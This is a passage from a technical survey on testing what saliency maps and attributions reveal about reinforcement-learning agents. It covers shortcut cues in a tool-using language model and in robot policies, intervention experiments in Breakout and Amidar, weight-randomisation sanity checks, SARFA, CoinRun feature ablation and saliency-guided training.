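Researchers have found similar shortcuts in much newer kinds of agent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model that can search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code is useful. The researchers attached an irrelevant cue to the factual questions, such as a line naming a made-up web index as the source. They then measured

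$$\Delta = \hat\pi(\text{search} \mid \text{question with cue}) - \hat\pi(\text{search} \mid \text{question without cue})$$

on mathematics problems, where search doesn't help. Here $\hat\pi$ is the observed rate of searching. Since each question appears both with and without the cue, a difference in its difficulty can't explain the result.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agent's search rate was 40.1% with the web-index cue and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it, so someone who checked only the final answers would hardly have noticed the difference in searching. The agent could search, ignore what it found and still solve the problem.

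Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably a cue, an instruction to put the final answer inside a pair of tags, accompanied factual questions in training. In the table, 100% means the cue always accompanied a factual question, and 50% means it was equally common with both kinds of question. DeepMath is a harder set of mathematics problems.

| Cue's correlation with search questions | Extra searches on DeepMath (points) | Extra searches on GSM8K (points) |
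|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely disappears between 80% and 70%, which suggests that a fairly modest number of counterexamples in the training data could prevent a shortcut. But the table covers one cue and one training run per row, on a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The threshold could easily be different for other cues or models.

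The shortcut also depended on what the agent had learned to do well. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics barely changed. Adding cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems produced no comparable rise in needless use of Python. The remedy was to subtract 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. After training with this penalty, the cues raised the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and the agent maintained its accuracy.

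### Robots that follow the camera angle

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one simulated test, the training data contained two tasks that involved picking up a bowl from different places, and each task had its own camera angle. A policy could therefore learn to use the instruction or the angle to decide which bowl to pick up. To separate the two cues, the researchers paired each instruction with the other task's camera angle.

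The widely used model π0 succeeded in 70% of episodes with the original pairings. With the pairings swapped, it never succeeded and went for the bowl that matched the camera angle in 99% of episodes. A smaller model, SmolVLA, never followed the camera angle, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of swapped episodes. Because a policy can avoid the shortcut and still fail to follow the instruction, a developer needs to record how often it does each.

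The swap exposed the shortcut, and the researchers then looked inside the networks to find where it came from. They compared the network's internal representation of the action in a swapped episode, $h$, with its average representations for the two original pairings:

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

Here $c_{\text{task}}$ comes from the pairing with the same instruction and $c_{\text{cue}}$ from the pairing with the same camera angle. A positive $m$ means the representation is closer to what the camera angle suggests. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, $m$ closely tracked how often the policies took the shortcut. The researchers also cut the connections from the image or the instruction to the action, one layer at a time, and recorded how $m$ changed. In the models they examined,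 the image pushed the action towards the cue in the early layers. The instruction corrected this in later layers in SmolVLA, but the correction was weak in π0.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, trains the visual part of the network to make the task harder for a separate classifier to identify from the image. This reduced π0's shortcut rate from 99% to 0% and raised its success in swapped episodes from 0% to 48%. It was less reliable on the newer π0.5, where one of three training runs still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. On a real robot that had to put a cup on the left or right, a SmolVLA variant followed the cup's colour and the background in every swapped trial before scrubbing. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction in every swapped trial, though this was a single training run.

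Gerigk and colleagues also tried the more obvious fix of penalising the network for attending to the image. They measured the effect with language share, which compares how much the action's representation shifts when the instruction changes with how much it shifts when the visual cue changes. The penalty pushed language share above 90% in every model tested, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of swapped episodes. A developer who had checked only language share would have thought the fault was largely fixed.

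## Breakout and Amidar: testing what saliency maps seem to show

Greydanus and colleagues could check their maps against the planted hints. Researchers usually have no known answer to check against, so they look at a map, watch the agent play and infer what it has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how often researchers test these inferences, then tested three by editing Breakout and Amidar.

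### Forty-six claims and three experiments

A review of 90 papers collected 46 claims, from 11 of the papers, that used a saliency map as evidence about an agent. All 46 treated the highlighted area as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

Annasamy and Sycara ran two of the three experiments. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it, and the agent went past without eating the pellet. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of ships. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them. In the third, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for oxygen, so they ran it several times and found that it mostly died of suffocation,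 not collisions.

The 7% is only a rough guide to common practice, because 17 of the 46 claims come from a single paper, *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018). One of those 17 claims is that a driving agent "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly reached its goal. Without that paper, the share of tested claims would be 3 in 29, or about 10%.

### Claims that an experiment can refute

The list also includes Zahavy and colleagues' claim that their Seaquest agent misunderstood divers as enemies. Atrey and colleagues object that no obvious experiment could show that an agent had *not* misunderstood something. They recommend a standard form for such claims:

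*X* is salient ⟹ the agent has learned *R*, resulting in *B*

Here *X* is a set of game concepts, such as bricks; *R* is a representation the network has learned; and *B* is behaviour over many frames. The Seaquest claim could become "divers are salient, so the agent has learned to respond to divers as it does to enemies, resulting in shots at divers." A developer could put a diver, an enemy or nothing in front of the submarine and count the shots. If the agent fired no more often at a diver than at empty water, the claim would be false.

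Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concepts in the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding faint noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the agent to a new position |

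Most saliency methods blur or mask pixels without changing the state of the game. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game's variables, and the game then renders the new image. Such an intervention can be "fat-hand", a term from causal modelling for one that unintentionally changes something else that matters. For example, moving the player away from one enemy also changes the player's distance from all the others.

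The same edit can fall into different categories depending on the claim being tested. Sliding Breakout's bricks sideways preserves the tunnel but moves it relative to the ball, so the edit is a fair test of whether the agent recognises tunnels but a fat-hand test of whether it aims at them.

### Breakout: moving the tunnel

Many researchers believe that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball into it, because a ball behind the wall hits many bricks in a row. Saliency maps seem to support this, since they often highlight the tunnel once it is open. In the recommended form, the claim is that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which leads it to move the paddle to send the ball there.

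To test it, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can edit every object. Their agent had trained with A2C for 40 million steps. They slid the bricks left and right and expected the saliency to follow the tunnel, but it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when the tunnel moved right. Neither moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks nor mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle restored the original pattern.

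This shows that the tunnel's saliency depends on where it is on the screen, not just on where the ball and paddle are relative to it. The agent might still aim at tunnels in the places where its own play usually opens them, which would be a real skill that doesn't transfer to other locations. The experiment can't show whether it does, because it measured saliency, not where the ball went. A developer could test this by starting many games from the edited frame, with and without the tunnel, and comparing how often the ball enters that column.

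### Amidar: changing the displayed score

In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which is surprising because the score has no effect on the game. The agent may have memorised a route and used the score to tell how far along it was. Amidar is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same scores.

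Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaged over 50 samples. All four changes made the agent play worse to some degree, usually because it died early. Yet the score's saliency over time was nearly the same as in the unedited game. The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Perturbation saliency |
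|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at one number | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 |

Object saliency masks a whole object with the background colour instead of blurring a patch. Its strongest correlation, 0.274, accounts for only 7.5% of the variation. The paper describes all but one of the object-saliency correlations as insignificant, but three of the four are significant by the p-values in its appendix. Those p-values are hard to interpret because successive frames are not independent. The researchers also set saliency to zero after the agent died, which could create some correlation by itself.

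The result shows that a change in saliency doesn't predict how badly the agent will play. But the agent did play worse when the score was wrong, so the map had highlighted a real dependence on the score, one that few developers would have thought to check.

A memorised route should also produce steady saliency. Suppose a policy turns left when the score is 40 and right when it is 41. Blurring the score disrupts the policy equally in both cases, so the saliency is the same, but showing 41 when the true score is 40 makes the agent turn right instead of left. A direct test of memorisation would display the score from a later point on the usual route and check whether the agent makes the move it usually makes at that point. The four changes couldn't test this well, because a score that jumps around or counts down is also unlike anything the agent saw in training.

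### Amidar: enemies near and far

Atrey and colleagues thought that enemies became more salient in the maps as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. They checked this pattern over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer and farther away. The table shows the correlation between each enemy's distance and its saliency, which should be negative if nearby enemies are more salient.

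| Enemy | Object saliency, observed | Object saliency, enemy moved | Perturbation saliency, observed | Perturbation saliency, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.0298, which would fit its p-value of 0.35.)

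For object saliency, the impression was mostly wrong. The paper also reports no correlation for perturbation saliency, but its numbers show a weak, highly significant correlation for each of the five enemies in ordinary play. Moving the enemies had little effect except for enemy 1, for which the researchers had the most data and found a correlation of −0.126 (p = 0.01). Because this was the only such result among five enemies, it is suggestive at best.

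A correlation is also a poor way to detect a danger zone. Suppose an enemy's distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the enemy is salient only when it is closer than 2. Saliency then depends entirely on distance, yet the correlation between them is only −0.24. Comparing the frames in which an enemy is about to reach the player with all the others would be more informative.

The claim about avoidance is untested, because Atrey and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent turned away from enemies. A developer could test it by placing an enemy just ahead of or behind the player and recording the next few moves.

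### Randomising the network's weights

These tests needed a game that researchers could edit. A developer without one can at least check whether a saliency method responds to what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and drew a new map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't help find faults in the learned weights.

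Plain gradients passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

Integrated gradients, and a simpler method that multiplies each gradient by its pixel's value, still produced a recognisable bird after the weights in several groups of layers had been randomised. The signs of the scores were by then unrelated to the originals, but a viewer who ignored the signs could easily have missed this. Multiplying by the pixel value gives every black pixel a score of zero, so on a mostly black Atari screen such a map would outline the objects whatever the network had learned.

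Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

Passing the weight test is weak evidence for a method, since a map of pure noise would also change every time. Whether a method fails may depend on the test images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used ordinary images, many of which show one main object. A map may outline that object for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for the random one. Game screens also contain many objects, so a developer should run the check on the agent's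 own frames.

### Counting only effects on the chosen action

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the weight test to DQN agents for four games. Most of the methods passed, but Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method did not. Its maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, although that layer has the most direct influence on the agent's choice.

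The maps were insensitive to the weights mainly because of the saliency formula. Replacing the blur with black circles made almost no difference, but measuring only the chosen action's value made the maps much more sensitive. The original formula adds up the changes in all the actions. A random output layer still turns a large change in the layer below into a large change in at least some of the actions, so the same areas probably keep their high scores.

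Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, had already criticised the formula for this reason and proposed an alternative called SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution). It removes or blurs part of the state $s$ to get $s'$, converts the Q-values into relative preferences $P$ with a softmax, and combines two quantities:

$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a), \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

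Here $\hat a$ is the chosen action, and $\Delta p$ is how much its preference falls. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the preferences among the *other* actions change, so $K$ is 1 if they stay the same and approaches 0 if they change a lot. The saliency $S$ is high only if both $\Delta p$ and $K$ are high.

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and chooses the first. The table compares SARFA with the older formula, which gives half the sum of the squared changes when applied to Q-values.

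| Object removed | Q-values afterwards | Older formula | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which makes every action better | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B, which helps only the chosen action | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C, which blocks the third action | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0.48 |

The older formula ranks C first, while SARFA ranks B first and ignores A. Ignoring A makes sense because A doesn't affect which action is best. Discounting C is harder to justify. Without C, the agent would have chosen the third action, so C is the most useful object on the list for a developer who wants to know why the agent didn't choose that action.

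Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly on chess, using the engine Stockfish. They gave 40 skilled players 15 puzzles each, with either no saliency map or a map from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' formula | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Change in the chosen move's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

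Both older methods left players worse off than having no map. But the study measures whether a map gives useful hints about a strong move, which isn't quite the same as showing how the engine chose it. Puri and colleagues also compared SARFA's maps with the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. SARFA scored a marked piece above an unmarked one in about 92% of comparisons, though this again measures agreement with people. SARFA can't highlight an empty square, because there is no piece on it to remove. For Atari, the paper has only example pictures.

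### Revealing the screen a few pixels at a time

A developer can also hide the regions that a map marks as important and see whether the agent acts differently or scores lower. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a common way to measure fidelity, along with hiding the unimportant regions and checking that little changes. As with removing a robot's sensors, the developer should compare the result with that of hiding a random region of the same size.

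Huber and colleagues thought this deletion test was too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps, so they ran it in reverse. They started with a completely hidden screen and revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with the most salient. If the map is good, the network's output should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

They hid the screen with either black or random noise, then measured the chosen action's Q-value and its advantage. The Q-value reflects how good the situation is. The advantage, which is the action's Q-value minus the average over all actions, reflects the choice. As in the gridworld, a feature that lowers every Q-value equally doesn't affect the choice, and it leaves the advantage unchanged.

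The table shows average areas over 1,000 states of Ms. Pac-Man. Occlusion covers small squares with one colour, and RISE covers random combinations of regions. Some values are negative because the agent's output can be negative when the screen is hidden.

| Method | Q-value, black screen | Advantage, black screen | Q-value, noise screen | Advantage, noise screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
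| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Greydanus and colleagues' blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

SARFA did better on the advantage score, which measures what it was designed to explain. With black masks and a black starting screen, it scored highest in three of the four games. In Breakout, it scored 0.53, behind the 0.71 of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the effects of hiding patches. But when the same SARFA maps were used to restore a screen of random noise, they did worse than a random map in all four games. Masking with blur instead of black improved the random-noise results but made most of the others much worse.

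A map therefore scores well largely when the method hides pixels in a similar way to the test. This makes it hard to pick a best method, and Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argues that each is suited to a narrower question. Ms. Pac-Man's background is black, so black masks effectively delete objects. With these masks, SARFA shows which objects' presence mattered for the agent's choice of action, and occlusion shows which mattered for its estimate of the situation. This difference may be why the other methods often highlighted the displayed score, while none of the SARFA maps that Huber inspected did.

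The settings also matter. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations and kept the best that took no more than three seconds per map. For SARFA, this was circles with a radius of 2 pixels, which had a tuning score of 1.46. A radius of 1 pixel scored 7.03 but took 12 seconds per map. A developer who needs only a few maps can use the slower setting.

These problems also arise outside games. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, notes that the result can depend on the size of the hidden regions, what replaces them and which output the researcher measures. Retraining the network on images without the salient pixels avoids testing it on inputs unlike its training data. According to that paper, Hooker and colleagues did this for image classifiers and found that several attribution methods performed close to random. An agent would have to learn the whole game again,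 which takes far more computation than retraining a classifier.

### Maps as a guide to experiments

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool", useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments support this, but they covered only three hypotheses in two games and used one training algorithm, so they can't show how often saliency-based explanations are wrong.

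We can accept this conclusion and still find saliency maps valuable for exploration. A game offers far more possible edits than anyone can try, and a map is a quick way to choose among them. For example, the maps had highlighted the bricks for the DQN and QR-DQN agents that failed when Beylier and colleagues recoloured them, as described in the previous section. But the bricks also had some saliency for the A2C and PPO agents, which played on almost as before, so a moderate score alone wasn't enough to predict a failure.

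Their approach also includes a version of the weight check. They used the same frames throughout training, so any change in the maps had to come from the network's weights and not from the edges or colours in the picture. They reproduced the main findings with three other saliency methods.

An experiment by Beylier and colleagues with a simulated arm shows how easy it is to skip the last step. The arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The agent's maps put more weight on its sense of the arm's position than on vision, which suggested that it had memorised where the buttons were. Beylier and colleagues then trained new agents with buttons that moved, and these agents attended significantly more to the buttons. This fits the hypothesis, but shows only that agents trained on a different task attend differently. The new agents also performed far worse, averaging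 −4.5 compared with 76.4. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the *original* agents and count their misses.

Nobody seems to have measured how much time saliency maps save. A fair comparison would give one group of developers saliency maps and another a list of objects to edit in random order, then count the faults each group found in the same number of experiments. Developers who use maps should also try editing a few things the maps don't highlight, in case the policy relies on them.

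Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, address a different problem, the lack of a complicated system whose workings are fully known. They rebuilt the Atari console in a form that gradient methods can analyse, and it exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a reference emulator in all 64 games they tested. Researchers could use a saliency method to identify which byte of memory determined a pixel, then check the answer against the program. So far Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this only for the path from the joystick to the screen, without measuring any method's accuracy. The console's logic also has no useful gradients, so they substitute those of a smoothed version, and a wrong answer could come from the smoothing. Passing such a test would show that a method works on a game program, but not that it works on a trained agent.

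## CoinRun: from an attribution to a change in the policy

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* tested claims about agents by editing the game, while Hilton, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) edited the agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. They used attributions to find the part of a network that detects a particular obstacle, disabled that part, and counted how often the agent then hit the obstacle.

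### Attributing to objects instead of pixels

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin at the end of a level while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. The game generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. The agent sees one 64 × 64 colour image at a time, with its velocity painted into the top left corner, and chooses among nine actions. It trained with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, so the value estimate is roughly the probability that it will finish the level, discounted slightly for the time it takes.

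A pixel map would show where on the screen the value estimate is sensitive, but not what the network detects there. Hilton and colleagues therefore attributed the outputs to the third of the network's five convolutional layers. At every position in the image, this layer has 32 channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. If $A(x)$ is the layer's activity for image $x$, and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, the scores are

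$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F\bigl(\alpha A(x)\bigr)\,d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

This is integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer. Yu and colleagues used the method to rank a walking robot's sensors. The attribution scores add up to the value estimate minus $F(0)$, the estimate when every activation in the layer is zero. The same formula works for the score of an action.

Averaging the gradient along the path helps when a response has levelled off. Suppose a coin detector with activity $a$ adds $0.4a$ to the value estimate until $a$ reaches 1, and nothing beyond that. At $a = 2$ the gradient is zero, so multiplying it by the activity would give the coin no credit. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 0.4 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.2. Multiplying this average by the activity of 2 gives 0.4, which is the coin's full effect on the value estimate.

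The researchers then used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the channels to a few weighted combinations. To see what each combination detected, they looked at the patches of screen that activated it most. Some combinations responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving left. The display colours each detected object and shows whether it raised or lowered the value estimate.

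### Tracing individual failures

The trained agent fails about 1 level in 200. Hilton and colleagues stepped through some of these failures and could usually see what had gone wrong. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network has no memory, so it couldn't take account of the buzzsaw while it was hidden. The agent drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another failure, the agent pressed down to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy.

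They also looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had implied. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect play.

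The article acknowledges that these examples are cherry-picked, and the explanations are interpretations of the display. A developer could test the hidden-buzzsaw explanation by replaying the same moment without the enemy and checking whether the agent changes course.

The signs of the scores can also be misleading. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value estimate by 2 points, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. A positive score for the coin therefore doesn't establish that the agent is pursuing the coin. When other researchers moved the coin to random places, agents trained with the coin always at the end often missed it and ran on to the end.

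### Making the agent blind to one obstacle

Suppose $v$ is the combination of channels that responds to buzzsaws. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes the $v$ component from the layer's activity and keeps everything at right angles to it. Hilton and colleagues multiplied the next layer's weights by $P$, so that the buzzsaw signal no longer reached it. Each combination consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit was close to disconnecting a single channel.

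They made a second version that was blind to left-moving enemies and ran each version on 10,000 levels. For comparison, they ran the original agent in a game with invisible buzzsaws. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
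| Blind to left-moving enemies | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buzzsaw edit made failures from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and barely changed the others. The enemy edit made failures from left-moving enemies 29 times as common, but it also raised failures from right-moving ones from 0.12% to 0.97%. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, so an enemy the agent failed to notice may have turned before the collision. The feature might also respond to some right-moving enemies. Testing on levels where enemies never turn would distinguish these explanations.

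This is much stronger evidence than a convincing map because the prediction could easily have failed. If the buzzsaw feature had coincided with buzzsaws without affecting the agent's actions, removing it would have changed nothing. If it had carried general information about the level, removing it would probably have increased every kind of failure. The two edits also act as controls for each other. The enemy edit left buzzsaw collisions at 0.36%, so damage to this layer doesn't automatically cause them. Disconnecting randomly chosen channels would have been a useful further control.

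The edit increased buzzsaw failures by only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the edit raised this figure to about 50% at most without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the display missed.

Both edits made the agent worse, as intended, and the article does not settle whether such edits can improve a policy. A developer could not have fixed any of the traced failures simply by deleting a feature. Deletion might work better for a shortcut, such as the hint pixels in Greydanus and colleagues' Atari games, if the policy had also learned to play without it.

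### More varied levels, more readable features

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features only when the agent had trained on many levels, so they proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data are diverse enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun's levels vary in how objects are arranged, and the interpretable features detect objects.

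To test the hypothesis, they trained two agents on each of seven fixed sets of levels. Two researchers then judged eight features per agent by whether each responded consistently to the same objects and had a sensible effect on the value estimate. The table shows averages over both agents and, for the feature judgments, over both researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
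|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. When an agent was trained on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through the level and its features responded to irrelevant background objects, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained.

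The results support the hypothesis, but the researchers still call it "highly unproven", and their judgements were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They weren't told the number of levels but could partly guess it from the smoothness of the value estimate. They also stopped collecting judgements once the trend seemed clear.

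If the hypothesis is right, the display would be least readable for the policies that have overfitted most, which is a problem for debugging. An unreadable display could serve as a warning, but running the agent on new levels shows overfitting more directly.

### Putting saliency into the training

A developer can also use saliency to shape a policy while it learns. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to base their Q-values on the pixels that a saliency map marks as important. Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary Q-value loss $L_Q$, so that training minimises $L_Q + \lambda L_C$, with

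$$L_C = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M_\rho,\,a)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The mask $M_\rho$ is 1 for the most salient pixels and 0 for the rest, so $s \odot M_\rho$ is the image with the less salient pixels blacked out. If the Q-value is 10 for the full image and 7 for the masked one, the penalty is $9\lambda$. The network can reduce this penalty by relying less on the blacked-out pixels.

A second loss makes the network predict its own mask:

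$$L_{SL} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{BCE}\bigl(\hat M(\tau(s),a),\,M_\rho\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\tau(s)$ is the image blended with an unrelated photograph, $\hat M$ is the predicted mask, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) measures how far $\hat M$ is from the clean image's mask. The network must predict which pixels mattered even when the photograph partly obscures them.

Agents trained for 500,000 steps on five simulated control tasks with a fixed background. The "easy" test replaced the background with video, and the "hard" test also replaced the ground and shadows. The table shows average returns for the SAC algorithm with neither loss, one loss or both.

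| Training method | Training background | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with masking penalty | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| Both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

Adding the masking penalty to mask prediction does not improve the return on the training background, but it doubles the return on the hard test. The best competing method, SVEA, averaged 468 on that test.

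*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a related method that trains the encoder, the part of the network that turns images into a compact representation. The agent learns many skills from recorded behaviour without rewards, and later uses a small set of rewarded examples to pick a skill for a new task without further training.

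Their saliency map is the gradient of the value estimate with respect to the image, and the masked image $o_\alpha$ keeps only the pixels with the largest gradients. The encoder learns from two prediction problems. One is to predict the next representation from the current image and action, with loss $L_D$. The other is to predict the action from the current image and the next representation, with loss $L_I$. It solves both for the full image $o$ and for the masked one:

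$$L_{\text{rep}} = L_D(o) + L_I(o) + \beta\,\bigl[L_D(o_\alpha) + L_I(o_\alpha)\bigr]$$

Across 16 tasks, the full method had the highest average return in all four groups. It averaged 453 on the two-legged Walker, compared with 401 for the best alternative, and 355 on a four-legged robot, compared with 266. On a robot arm the two were nearly equal, at 41 and 40. The tests used new goals but not new backgrounds, so they don't measure whether the agent can ignore unfamiliar scenery.

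The full method also includes a new type of policy network, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of saliency, but varying $\beta$ does. On Walker, with one of the four datasets, the average return was 341 with $\beta = 0$, 439 with $\beta = 0.5$ and 396 with $\beta = 1$. The saliency terms therefore helped, but giving them too much weight reduced the gain. Sun and colleagues suggest that an encoder that focuses too much on salient regions misses other information about how the robot moves.

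### Whether the gain vindicates the maps

Higher returns show that the training methods work, but not that the maps correctly described the policy. Bertoin and colleagues used guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' weight test and produced maps resembling an edge detector's output. A mask that only outlined the robot could help an agent ignore the background, even if it didn't show what the agent was using at the time.

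Blacking out part of an image might also help by itself, because it prevents the network from relying on any single detail. Neither paper's main ablation compares the saliency mask with a random mask of the same size or with one drawn by an edge detector. If the random mask gave the same returns, saliency would have contributed nothing. If the edge detector's mask did as well, the gain would come from highlighting objects rather than from identifying what the policy depends on.

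Training also makes the maps more accurate, because the masking penalty pushes the network to depend on whatever the map highlights. A map that was wrong at first can therefore become right. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes reasonably good early maps. In a game with planted hints, an early map might highlight the hints, and the penalty would teach the agent to rely on them more. The researchers' tests couldn't reveal this problem, because the training background was not a cue to the right action.

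### Resolution and a game with small targets

Researchers also use saliency to explain why one network design performs better than another. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (May 2026), Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues compared two designs by training agents on 16 procedurally generated games, with images from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels. Impala, which is widely used, passes every position of its final feature map to the next layer, so that layer's size grows with the square of the resolution. Impoola first averages each feature over all positions, which keeps the next layer's size constant.

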